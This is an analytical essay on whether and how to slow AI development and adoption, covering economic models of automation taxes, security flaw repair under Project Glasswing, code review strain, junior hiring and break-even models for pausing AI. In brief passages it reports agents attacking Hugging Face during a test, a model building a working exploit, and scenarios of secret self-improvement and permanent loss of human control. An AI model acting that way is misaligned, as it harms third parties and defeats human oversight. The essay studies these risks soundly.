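In *Optimal Gradualism*, the economists Lehr and Restrepo (2024) work out how much to slow a new technology when displaced workers take time to find other jobs. In their model, the technology eventually makes everyone richer but hurts some workers in the meantime. Machines can do certain jobs at a falling cost, so wages in those jobs fall too. All workers start out alike, and none has insurance against being in one of those jobs when the machines arrive. Each year a small, fixed share of the affected workers moves to other work, where wages are rising.

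Lehr and Restrepo fitted this model to data on Americans who did routine work, such as clerks and production workers, in the mid-1980s. Each year, 2.7% of the affected workers moved to other kinds of work. At that rate, it would take about 26 years for half of them to move, or about 15 years if younger workers who start in other jobs gradually replace those who retire.

A tax on automation would keep wages higher in the affected jobs while many people still depended on them. A small tax would cost the economy little, because it would prevent only the automation that was barely worth doing. As workers left those jobs, fewer would benefit from the tax, so the government should phase it out. The best tax would start at 7% to 16%, depending on whether workers can save, borrow and share risks.

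Lehr and Restrepo measure gains and losses as equivalent percentage changes in lifetime consumption. Without the tax, automation leaves the affected workers 1% to 3% worse off and other workers 8% better off. The tax improves the affected workers' result by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to turn their loss into a gain, and reduces the other workers' gain by 1 to 2 points.

This result supports slower adoption but not slower development. Lehr and Restrepo also calculated that society would have been 0.42% worse off if the technology itself had advanced 50% more slowly, with no tax. Slower progress protects the same wages as a tax, but it makes each machine less productive and raises no revenue. In their model, faster progress always leaves society better off once the government has set the best tax.

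In Lehr and Restrepo's theory, faster progress can do harm when there is no tax. It is more likely to help if workers change jobs quickly and the technology improves slowly at first, but AI may not meet either condition. The theory leaves out the chance that the technology itself could cause a catastrophe.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) justify a similar tax on different grounds in *Inefficient Automation*. In their model, displaced workers are slow to change occupation, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and lose 18% of their productivity when they move. They also cannot borrow against the better wages they expect later. When firms decide how much to automate, they ignore that wages will fall when these workers can least afford it. Firms therefore automate too quickly, even by the standards of a government that does not care about inequality.

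The best policy in this model starts with a tax of about 5%, raises it to almost 7% over a decade and ends it after about 25 years. Automation then takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. The affected workers gain 0.80%, other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, which leaves society 0.20% better off overall. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put the overall gain at 4%. Both versions favour slowing automation, but such a large revision is a reason to distrust any exact figure.

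In either model, a government that could give displaced workers enough money at the right time would have no reason to slow automation. But this would be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the average affected worker would need about $19,000 to gain as much as from the tax, which comes to roughly $1.1 trillion in total. An American programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade would cost about $28 billion on the same basis. It can also be hard to tell who deserves help. Lehr and Restrepo cite evidence that for every dollar workers lost to trade, payments from that programme rose by less than a cent.

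Both models depend on displaced workers eventually finding work that machines cannot do more cheaply. Amodei suspects that AI may cause lasting job losses because it can replace human thinking so broadly. If AI later took over the new jobs too, a temporary tax would only postpone the loss. But if new jobs existed and AI spread faster than earlier machines, the case for delay could be stronger than these figures indicate, because Beraja and Zorzi found that the benefits of slowing automation grew when the wage gap opened faster than it had in the past. Neither model covers courts, schools or regulators, so the capacity rule needs separate evidence for them.

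### Deciding when capacity is sufficient

Nobody can say in general when a society is ready for more capable AI. A country's capacity to govern AI includes its research, infrastructure and laws. Xavier notes that comparable data are scarce and that policies keep changing. A regulator who combined all this into a single score would have to decide, without much evidence, whether well-trained judges make up for badly prepared schools.

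A workable rule could instead use particular signs of trouble. A legislature might decide that nobody should wait more than six months for a hearing. It would still be judging how long people should have to wait, but citizens could understand and dispute that judgement without knowing anything about AI. Xavier suggests setting such triggers in advance, so that a given pattern of incidents automatically brings in stricter controls.

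The trigger would also have to work early enough. In the office example with the fastest growth, the backlog passes six months' work in the ninth month. If officials then took three months to respond, it would reach 16 months' work before they acted. They would do better to watch how fast new cases arrive. They would also need to find out why the backlog was growing, because a government that cut the number of judges could otherwise blame AI for the delay.

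### Institutions that never become ready

A profession that AI threatens has a reason to say it needs more time to adapt, and it can repeat that claim every year. In 1961, rich countries began restricting cotton textile imports under a "short-term" arrangement to protect their own mills. Governments renewed and extended the restrictions, which lasted until 2005. If the pace of AI development depended on institutions' capacity to adapt, universities or licensed professions could delay it in the same way to avoid competition.

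The textile restrictions ended because governments had agreed in the 1990s on an end date ten years away. A capacity rule could likewise give each institution a fixed period to adapt and require a new public decision to extend it. Outsiders should judge whether the institution is ready, because an institution assessing itself would have the same conflict of interest as an AI company grading its own safety tests. But a deadline does not guarantee steady preparation. The textile agreement let importing countries wait until the last day to lift restrictions on almost half of the covered trade.

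Fear of endless delay can also push governments to move too fast. Colombia planned to open its economy to trade gradually in the 1990s, but by 1992 it had cut average tariffs on manufactured imports from 40% to about 13%, partly because officials feared that opponents would block a slower reform. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a more gradual reform would have been better, with a quarter of the original tariffs still in place in 2000. A sudden reform would have been best only if workers had changed jobs at a rate of about 20% a year, instead of the actual 3%. But their calculation assumes that the government could have kept to a gradual plan, and the Colombian officials doubted that it could.

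### Learning through use

The most serious objection comes from Cohen and Levinthal's own theory. If organisations learn mainly by building on what they already know, those with little contact with AI will stay unprepared for it. Delay could leave them further behind when more capable models arrive. Lehr and Restrepo describe a similar problem for workers. A tax that keeps wages up in a declining job gives people less reason to leave it, so the government should phase the tax out sooner. If workers respond strongly enough to the incentive, the government should later subsidise automation to encourage them to move.

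This objection is strong against keeping AI out of institutions, but weaker against slowing the development of new models. Courts and schools can keep learning from existing models while companies take longer to build the next ones. Staged release would also let some institutions try a new model before everyone has to deal with it. People need both experience and time to learn from it, and a clerk with a 16-month backlog has little time to redesign how the office handles cases.

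Some mistakes do too much harm for institutions to learn by making them. A school can abandon a bad policy on AI after a year, but a country may not recover so easily from an attack on its power grid. Institutions that face severe harm need to practise with simulations and restricted access to AI before the danger is real. What institutions learn may also go out of date. A school that has redesigned its examinations for AI that answers questions may have to start again when AI can complete an entire course. If new models arrive before institutions have adapted to the last ones, institutions will not catch up through more exposure to AI alone.

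## How fast institutions are adapting now

An institution keeps up with AI if it handles new work about as fast as AI creates it. Software maintainers and engineering departments record both how much work arrives and how much they handle, so researchers can compare the two directly. The evidence on employers and regulators is less complete and easier to dispute.

### Software flaws found and repaired

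On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public but gave access to organisations whose software many others depend on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. This programme, Project Glasswing, deliberately created the kind of adaptation buffer that Toner describes.

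Finding software flaws became much easier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

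Repairs came much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May, the counts of serious flaws were:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported finding | 6,202 |
| Security experts checked | 1,752 |
| Experts confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the maintainers about | 530 |
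| Maintainers repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts 97 repairs among 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, which leaves 22 repairs among the 1,066 less serious ones, or about 2%. Maintainers therefore seem to have dealt with the serious flaws first.

On average, a serious flaw took two weeks to repair, and users are protected only once they install the repair. Some maintainers, already flooded with poor AI-written bug reports from other people, asked Anthropic to slow down. The 14% is an early figure, since finders usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw and much of that time remained.

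Companies that fix their own code can move faster. In three weeks, business customers used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic thinks they were faster mainly because they did not have to wait for volunteers.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would get access, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many competitors to have similar models within six to 12 months. OpenAI began its restricted release of GPT-6 Astra in September, five months after Glasswing started.

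The head start let Mozilla and other partners fix hundreds of flaws before such models spread. Nobody knows how many attacks this prevented, and most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells security tools. The open-source figures suggest that paying more people to write patches would have made the head start more useful.

### Code written and code reviewed

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in ten months, by which time the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

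AI probably caused only part of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, removed changes that affected everybody in the same month, and estimated a gain of 1.46 times. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, which makes it a favourable case.

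Engineers at the company normally check each other's code before it goes into the product. The number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved without comment roughly twice as many as before.

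The company seems to have coped, since engineers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes. But this is a rough measure of quality, because it misses faults that surface later and does not show whether anyone still understands the code. The company kept up by having people check less, which works only if the automated reviewers catch what people would have caught.

Human review is also limited in public code, including code for building AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with public AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of changes from developers who run fleets of AI agents. Agents do not explain the entire gap, because people reviewed only about half of these developers' changes in early 2024, before agents were in use. *These Aren't the Reviews You're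 Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 changes that agents wrote for popular projects, although someone may have read them without leaving a comment.

Developers using AI tools have increased their output of code far more than their output of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and matched each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of AI tools, developers saved 180% more batches of code, worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more finished versions. App stores also gained new products, but total use of new apps did not rise. The study offers little evidence about quality and excludes software that companies write for themselves.

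Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the human work that still has to follow the coding. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weight on both, shows how tight the limit is:

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the amount of code, *H* is the human work of reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* doubles, output rises by 127%. In such a firm, a better coding model adds little output until the firm expands or automates review and release.

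Most American firms still do not report using AI. In September 2023, 3.7% of them told the Census Bureau that they used it, according to the research group Employ America. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share had reached 22% by 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. Part of the rise since 2023 comes from the Bureau broadening its question. The survey also counts a shop that uses AI to write advertisements the same way as a bank that has rebuilt its operations around it.

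### Jobs for young workers

Employers have cut back on hiring young people for work that AI can do, but economists disagree about whether AI is the reason. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

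The shortfall was 15% a year earlier, and it comes mainly from reduced hiring. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the records show no widespread job losses. This kind of comparison can show a growing gap between two groups but not its cause, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

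Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring, because beginners are harder to supervise and teach from a distance. The jobs that can be done from home are also mostly the ones AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became undetectable.

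The timing partly supports Lambert and Schindler. In the Forked Lightning newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. But remote work does not readily explain why the gap in the payroll data kept widening until mid-2026, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after allowing for remote work. The studies also measured different things, as Lambert and Schindler looked at the balance between junior and senior hires up to 2025, while the payroll study counted young workers.

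Unemployment figures suggest less disruption. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates relative to other workers. In June, Fortune (2026) put the graduates' rate at 5.6%, about the same as a year earlier, compared with 4.2% for all workers. This does not contradict the payroll study, because the unemployment rate counts graduates as employed even if they did not find the work they trained for, such as a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café.

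Rost and Stephany ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. They randomly assigned the managers to imagine needing more staff either for standardised tasks or for tasks that required judgement. Those asked about judgement tasks were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Because the assignment was random, the type of task caused this difference. But the question was hypothetical, and some managers may act differently when they have to pay a salary.

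If remote work caused most of the 19% shortfall, a government that applied a capacity rule and slowed AI in response would do little for young workers.

### Regulators that were not ready

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law postponed them to December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as toys, the law moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

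When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it explained that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance, and that some member states were late appointing authorities to enforce the law. It first wanted the duties to begin a few months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. The final law sets fixed dates instead. The delay also responded to pressure from industry. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause and warned that the rules would hurt Europe's competitiveness.

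The Commission's first proposal tied the timing of the law, rather than the pace of AI development, to institutions' capacity. Regulators got more time, while companies could keep developing and selling AI. A company that finished a new model every two months would finish eight during the 16-month postponement. The delay did not affect the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

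Public bodies that test frontier models have grown from almost nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute, which began work in 2023, reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year in 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was roughly that much every half day. The institute tested more than 30 models in its first two years, or just over one a month, which is enough to examine the most important releases but not every version companies use internally. Its American counterpart started smaller. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Neither institute can forbid a release, and both depend on companies for early access to models.

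Regulators cannot catch up just by buying AI. Drawing on digital government research, Xavier argues that public bodies benefit from AI only if they also change their routines, structures and culture.

Governments can act faster when they already have the legal power. In 2026, according to a notice from Anthropic, the US government used an export control directive to suspend all access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive restricted access to finished models and did not regulate how fast Anthropic could develop new ones.

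### The view that slow adoption protects society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society has more time to adapt than AI's technical progress suggests. They think AI can spread only as fast as people and organisations change, and that it spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also cited a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it was used in at most 3.5% of working hours. They want governments to make society more resilient, and they oppose drastic measures such as limiting who may build powerful models.

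Much of the evidence from firms supports the view that AI is taking effect slowly. The number of software releases grew far less than the amount of code, and in 2026 fewer than a quarter of American firms used AI. Even at the company He and colleagues studied, AI had no clear effect on output in code dating from before 2022. If most of AI's effects on jobs and schools arrive this slowly, governments can respond without slowing research.

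But the bottlenecks that slow adoption are not permanent. Human review was one at that company, and its engineers eased it within a year by letting AI do more of the checking. Firms have a commercial reason to remove any delay, including one that protects other people, so a bottleneck is weak protection unless a law or a professional rule keeps it in place.

A technology can also overload an institution when very few people have adopted it, because it can affect people who don't use it. Only Anthropic and about 50 other organisations had Mythos Preview when volunteer maintainers began asking for fewer reports.

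### Harms that need no wide adoption

Some of the most serious harms require only one user, or no users outside the company. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices, and built an attack that would have let a criminal set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw. Otherwise, one attacker with such a model could have deceived people who had never used AI. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous for the same reason.

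Other harms can begin before a model has any customers, and slow adoption by hospitals or law firms offers no protection against them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the three models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were still unreleased when METR reported it. A thief who copied a model's weights could also use the model before its release.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that capability is different from power, and that the best defences against misuse often lie outside the model. An AI system that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but email filters and security staff can stop the fraud. They also expect AI to help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Glasswing supports this in Mozilla's case, but much less so for volunteers who had repaired one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them.

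Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have also accepted a limit to their view that AI is a normal technology. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI able to do almost everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that a secret, runaway cycle of AI improving itself inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

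Slow adoption can increase the danger from cyberattacks. A criminal can use a new model the day he gets it, while a hospital may take months to install the security update that would have stopped him.

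## What delay costs and what it buys

If AI companies slowed down, hospitals would have longer to install security updates, but their patients might also wait longer for treatments that AI could help discover. Delay is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the benefits it postpones:

Δ*p* × *H* > *B*

Here Δ*p* is how much the delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe, *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do, and *B* is what people lose by waiting.

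### The break-even point for people now alive

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. The delay would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by about 0.07 percentage points (6 million divided by 8.2 billion). If AI would prevent all 60 million deaths, the required reduction would be about 0.7 points.

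A shorter delay needs a proportionally smaller reduction in risk to break even. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, Anthropic's six-week delay would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.008 percentage points, even if it delayed those benefits for the whole world.

These are small numbers, but a delay can't remove more risk than there is. Someone who thinks AI has a 0.05% chance of killing everyone can't justify a year's delay this way, even if the delay made AI perfectly safe. A delay also has to make AI safer, since a year in which nobody learns anything loses the same 6 million lives.

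The calculation treats all deaths alike, although most people who die in a given year are old. If a treatment gave each of them ten more years, compared with the roughly 40 years the average person has left, the lower break-even point would fall to about 0.02 points. If AI cured ageing, the original figures would roughly hold, because each person saved would gain centuries and a catastrophe would take those centuries from everyone else.

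### Future people, uncertain benefits and existing AI

If future people count too, extinction is a much greater loss. Counting 100 future people for every person now alive lowers the break-even point from 0.07 to about 0.0007 percentage points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, if everyone who might ever live counts equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

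Postponed cures hardly matter on that scale, but other threats to humanity do. Advanced AI might protect people from engineered pandemics, for example, so delay would leave them exposed for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it if it is low. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and AI would remove them, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to break even. That is close to the 0.07 points for people now alive. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, made this kind of comparison and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

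Uncertain benefits count in proportion to their probability. If AI has a 30% chance of preventing a tenth of deaths and otherwise prevents none, the break-even point for people now alive falls to about 0.02 points. Delaying a model may not delay treatments if drug companies already have more candidates than they can put through clinical trials.

A pause in frontier training also lets people keep the benefits that existing AI can already provide. If today's models could prevent 8% of deaths and a new one would raise that to 10%, delaying the new one would mean 1.2 million more deaths a year, and the break-even point would be about 0.015 percentage points. People therefore lose much less from a pause in training than from a pause in the use of AI, unless the main benefits need much more capable models.

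### Adopting a technology while its harms are unknown

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that is more productive than the old one but might be harmful. If it is harmful, a disaster will reveal this at an unknown time, and some industries using it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful.

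Industries differ in how much damage they would do. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) derives the greatest damage at which an industry should still adopt the technology. In a simplified form, with every industry gaining equally, it is:

*L* = 1 + (ρ − *g*ₙ) × [(1 − 1/*Q*)/*h* − (1/*Q*)/(ρ − *g*ₒ)]

*L* is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of what the new technology produces. *Q* is the new technology's productivity divided by the old technology's. *h* is the estimated yearly chance of a disaster that the industry could not undo. The discount rate ρ is how much less people value later gains and losses, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies.

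Suppose the new technology is twice as productive, *h* is 1%, ρ is 5% and the old technology grows by 1% a year. If the new one grows by 2% a year, *L* is about 2.1. If it grows by 4%, *L* is about 1.4, because an industry that can't switch back would suffer damage that grows as fast as the technology. An industry with potential damage of 1.5 should therefore adopt the slower-growing technology but wait with the faster-growing one. If enough safe years pass for *h* to fall to 0.5%, *L* rises to about 1.9 and the industry should adopt the faster-growing one.

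Gradual adoption is therefore usually best, starting with industries where AI would do little damage. Companies that ignore the damage to others adopt it too early. A single rule for all industries helps but is usually not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular industries could work best.

This argument supports slowing adoption but not development, since the technology keeps improving while industries wait. It also assumes that evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans found in 2025 that when people learn about the harms through use, faster adoption is generally better.

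### Keeping the option to stop

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning through use with learning over time. In their model, a company can expand a technology but never shrink it again. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and evidence about which it is arrives both as the company expands it and as time passes. A regulator wants to choose the levels ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on that maximise the expected value of:

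*V*(ℓ₁) + β*V*(ℓ₂) + β²*V*(ℓ₃) + …

*V* is society's gain or loss in a period, given the evidence so far. β is below 1, so later periods count for less. Each level must be at least as high as the one before.

A two-year example, without discounting, shows why waiting can be worthwhile. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing society 10 units of benefit a year and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm.

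- Going ahead is worth 2 units a year on average, or 4 over both years.
- If people wait a year, learn the truth and proceed only if the technology is good, the average is 8.
- If the company could withdraw the technology, starting at once and stopping after a year of bad results would be worth 10.

Waiting is best here only because the company cannot reverse the expansion and people may learn the truth during the first year. If the chance of learning it that year were less than one in three, going ahead at once would be better. The argument applies mainly to irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights.

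Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on each step that changes as evidence arrives, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows or how much the company cares about harm to others. If the company expands more slowly than the limit, perhaps because it has private evidence of danger, society does no worse than if the regulator had chosen the levels directly. The proof doesn't specify the limit, which depends on the regulator's estimate of the danger.

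### Economic growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asks how long society should run an AI that speeds up growth but could cause extinction at any time. In his simplest model, running it for *T* years multiplies consumption by e^(*gT*), and the chance of surviving is e^(−δ*T*), where *g* is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Society should stop when:

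*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life divided by the value of that year's consumption. This ratio is about 6 in the United States today and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money.

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society should stop when the ratio reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

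| If each doubling of consumption adds | Run the AI for | Chance of extinction | Consumption multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wellbeing as the last doubling | 40 years | 33% | 55 |
| Half as much as the last doubling | 4.5 years | 4% | 1.6 |

People who agree about the growth rate and the danger could still disagree about whether to accept a one in three chance of extinction. Jones also finds that society should tolerate much more risk if AI helps people live longer, because the value of extra years of life falls more slowly than the value of extra consumption.

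### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people longer lives on average as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%. If success would extend the 40 years only to 60, the limit is 33%.

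A choice of when to launch lowers the acceptable risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls steadily at rate *r* as safety research advances. If people die at rate *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ afterwards, the best time to wait is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, they should launch at once. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, which gives these waiting times:

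| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at first | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits mostly come when research moves at a moderate pace, because very slow research usually makes waiting pointless and very fast research soon removes the need to wait. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years, because distant centuries of life count for less.

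The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. An annual death rate of 1/40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, because the model spreads deaths evenly over time when they will mostly come decades from now. With today's death rate in the formula, the eight-month wait becomes more than 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the difference shows that Bostrom's case for haste depends heavily on this simplification.

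Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours moving quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In one of his scenarios, the technology is five years away and safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year until then. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause once the technology arrives is 1.3 years. But if medical advances had already made people live much longer, fewer people would die during the wait. In a scenario where the technology exists now and the risk is again 50%, such advances would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

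Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people also care about their children's future and don't want the world to end. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that considering only existing people is one part of a fuller moral view and that he would not endorse it on its own. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who criticises the paper in *Full speed ahead*, still counts it as an argument for accelerating AI.

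### Where the models disagree

| Model | What waiting achieves | What people lose by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Shows whether the technology is harmful | Higher productivity | Adopt gradually, starting where damage would be small |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Shows whether it is harmful, while stopping is still possible | The technology's benefits | Limit each step and adjust the limit to the evidence |
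| Jones | Nothing, since each year of use is equally dangerous | Faster growth | Use AI for a time, then stop |
| Bostrom | Makes AI safer | Longer and better lives | Usually wait a short time, late in development |

Jones and Bostrom differ most over whether time makes AI safer. In Jones's simplest model the yearly risk never changes, so a pause before starting would gain nothing, whereas Bostrom's calculation depends on the risk falling over time. They also differ over the benefit of AI, which is mainly money in Jones's simplest model and mainly longer life in Bostrom's.

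The other two models can favour waiting even if nobody does safety research, because evidence arrives anyway. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he adds safety tests to his model. The best plan is then to launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they don't. None of these models supports fixing the length of a delay in advance.

### How productive safety research has to be

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the productivity of safety research as the central unknown. Safety research builds up knowledge, and each addition makes every later model less dangerous by a given proportion, which nobody has measured.

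Gan's scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements. It covers the 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI is 75%. Gan infers the productivity of safety research from the group's judgement that a system of strict safety reviews would lower this to about 40%, which he treats as equivalent to a year's pause at the start. This implies that a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Gan's equation shows what the same pause would achieve if research were less productive:

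| Productivity compared with Gan's figure | Chance of catastrophe after a year's pause |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 25% | 67% |
| None | 76% |

A pause in which nobody learns anything slightly increases the risk, because the existing model remains dangerous while people wait. But if the pause is only a quarter as productive as assumed, it still cuts the risk by about eight percentage points. That is far more than the break-even reduction of 0.7 points, even if only a fifth of such catastrophes killed everyone.

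How productive research is matters more when the initial risk is low. By Gan's figure, a year of research removes about 64% of the risk, so it would cut a 1% risk of everyone dying by 0.64 percentage points. That would justify a year's delay if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, but not quite if it would prevent all of them. If a year of research removed only 10% of the risk, the cut would be 0.1 points, which is barely enough even if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths. Much of the disagreement about delay comes from two unknowns, the initial risk and how fast research reduces it.

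A regulator can't safely promise both a strict limit on danger and a short delay without knowing how productive safety research is. Without that research, the final model in Gan's scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. If a company devotes all its compute to safety, the danger halves every 2.9 months, so reaching the limit takes at least 17.2 months. A maximum delay of one year would give the company 30 months in total to finish development. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the danger limit and the deadline.

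Gan does find a policy that keeps both at 69%. The company spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development schedule and uses all its spare compute for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers receive no service until development ends. Over five years, they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received. If the company had better evidence that safety research is productive, it could pause for less time and serve customers sooner.

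### Paying for safety without a delay

Companies can also reduce risk by giving customers less compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares taking the extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. If it comes from customers in the same 18-month scenario, they lose the equivalent of about two months' service, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the initial risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. The company should use more of that compute early, because early discoveries protect against more of the later danger.

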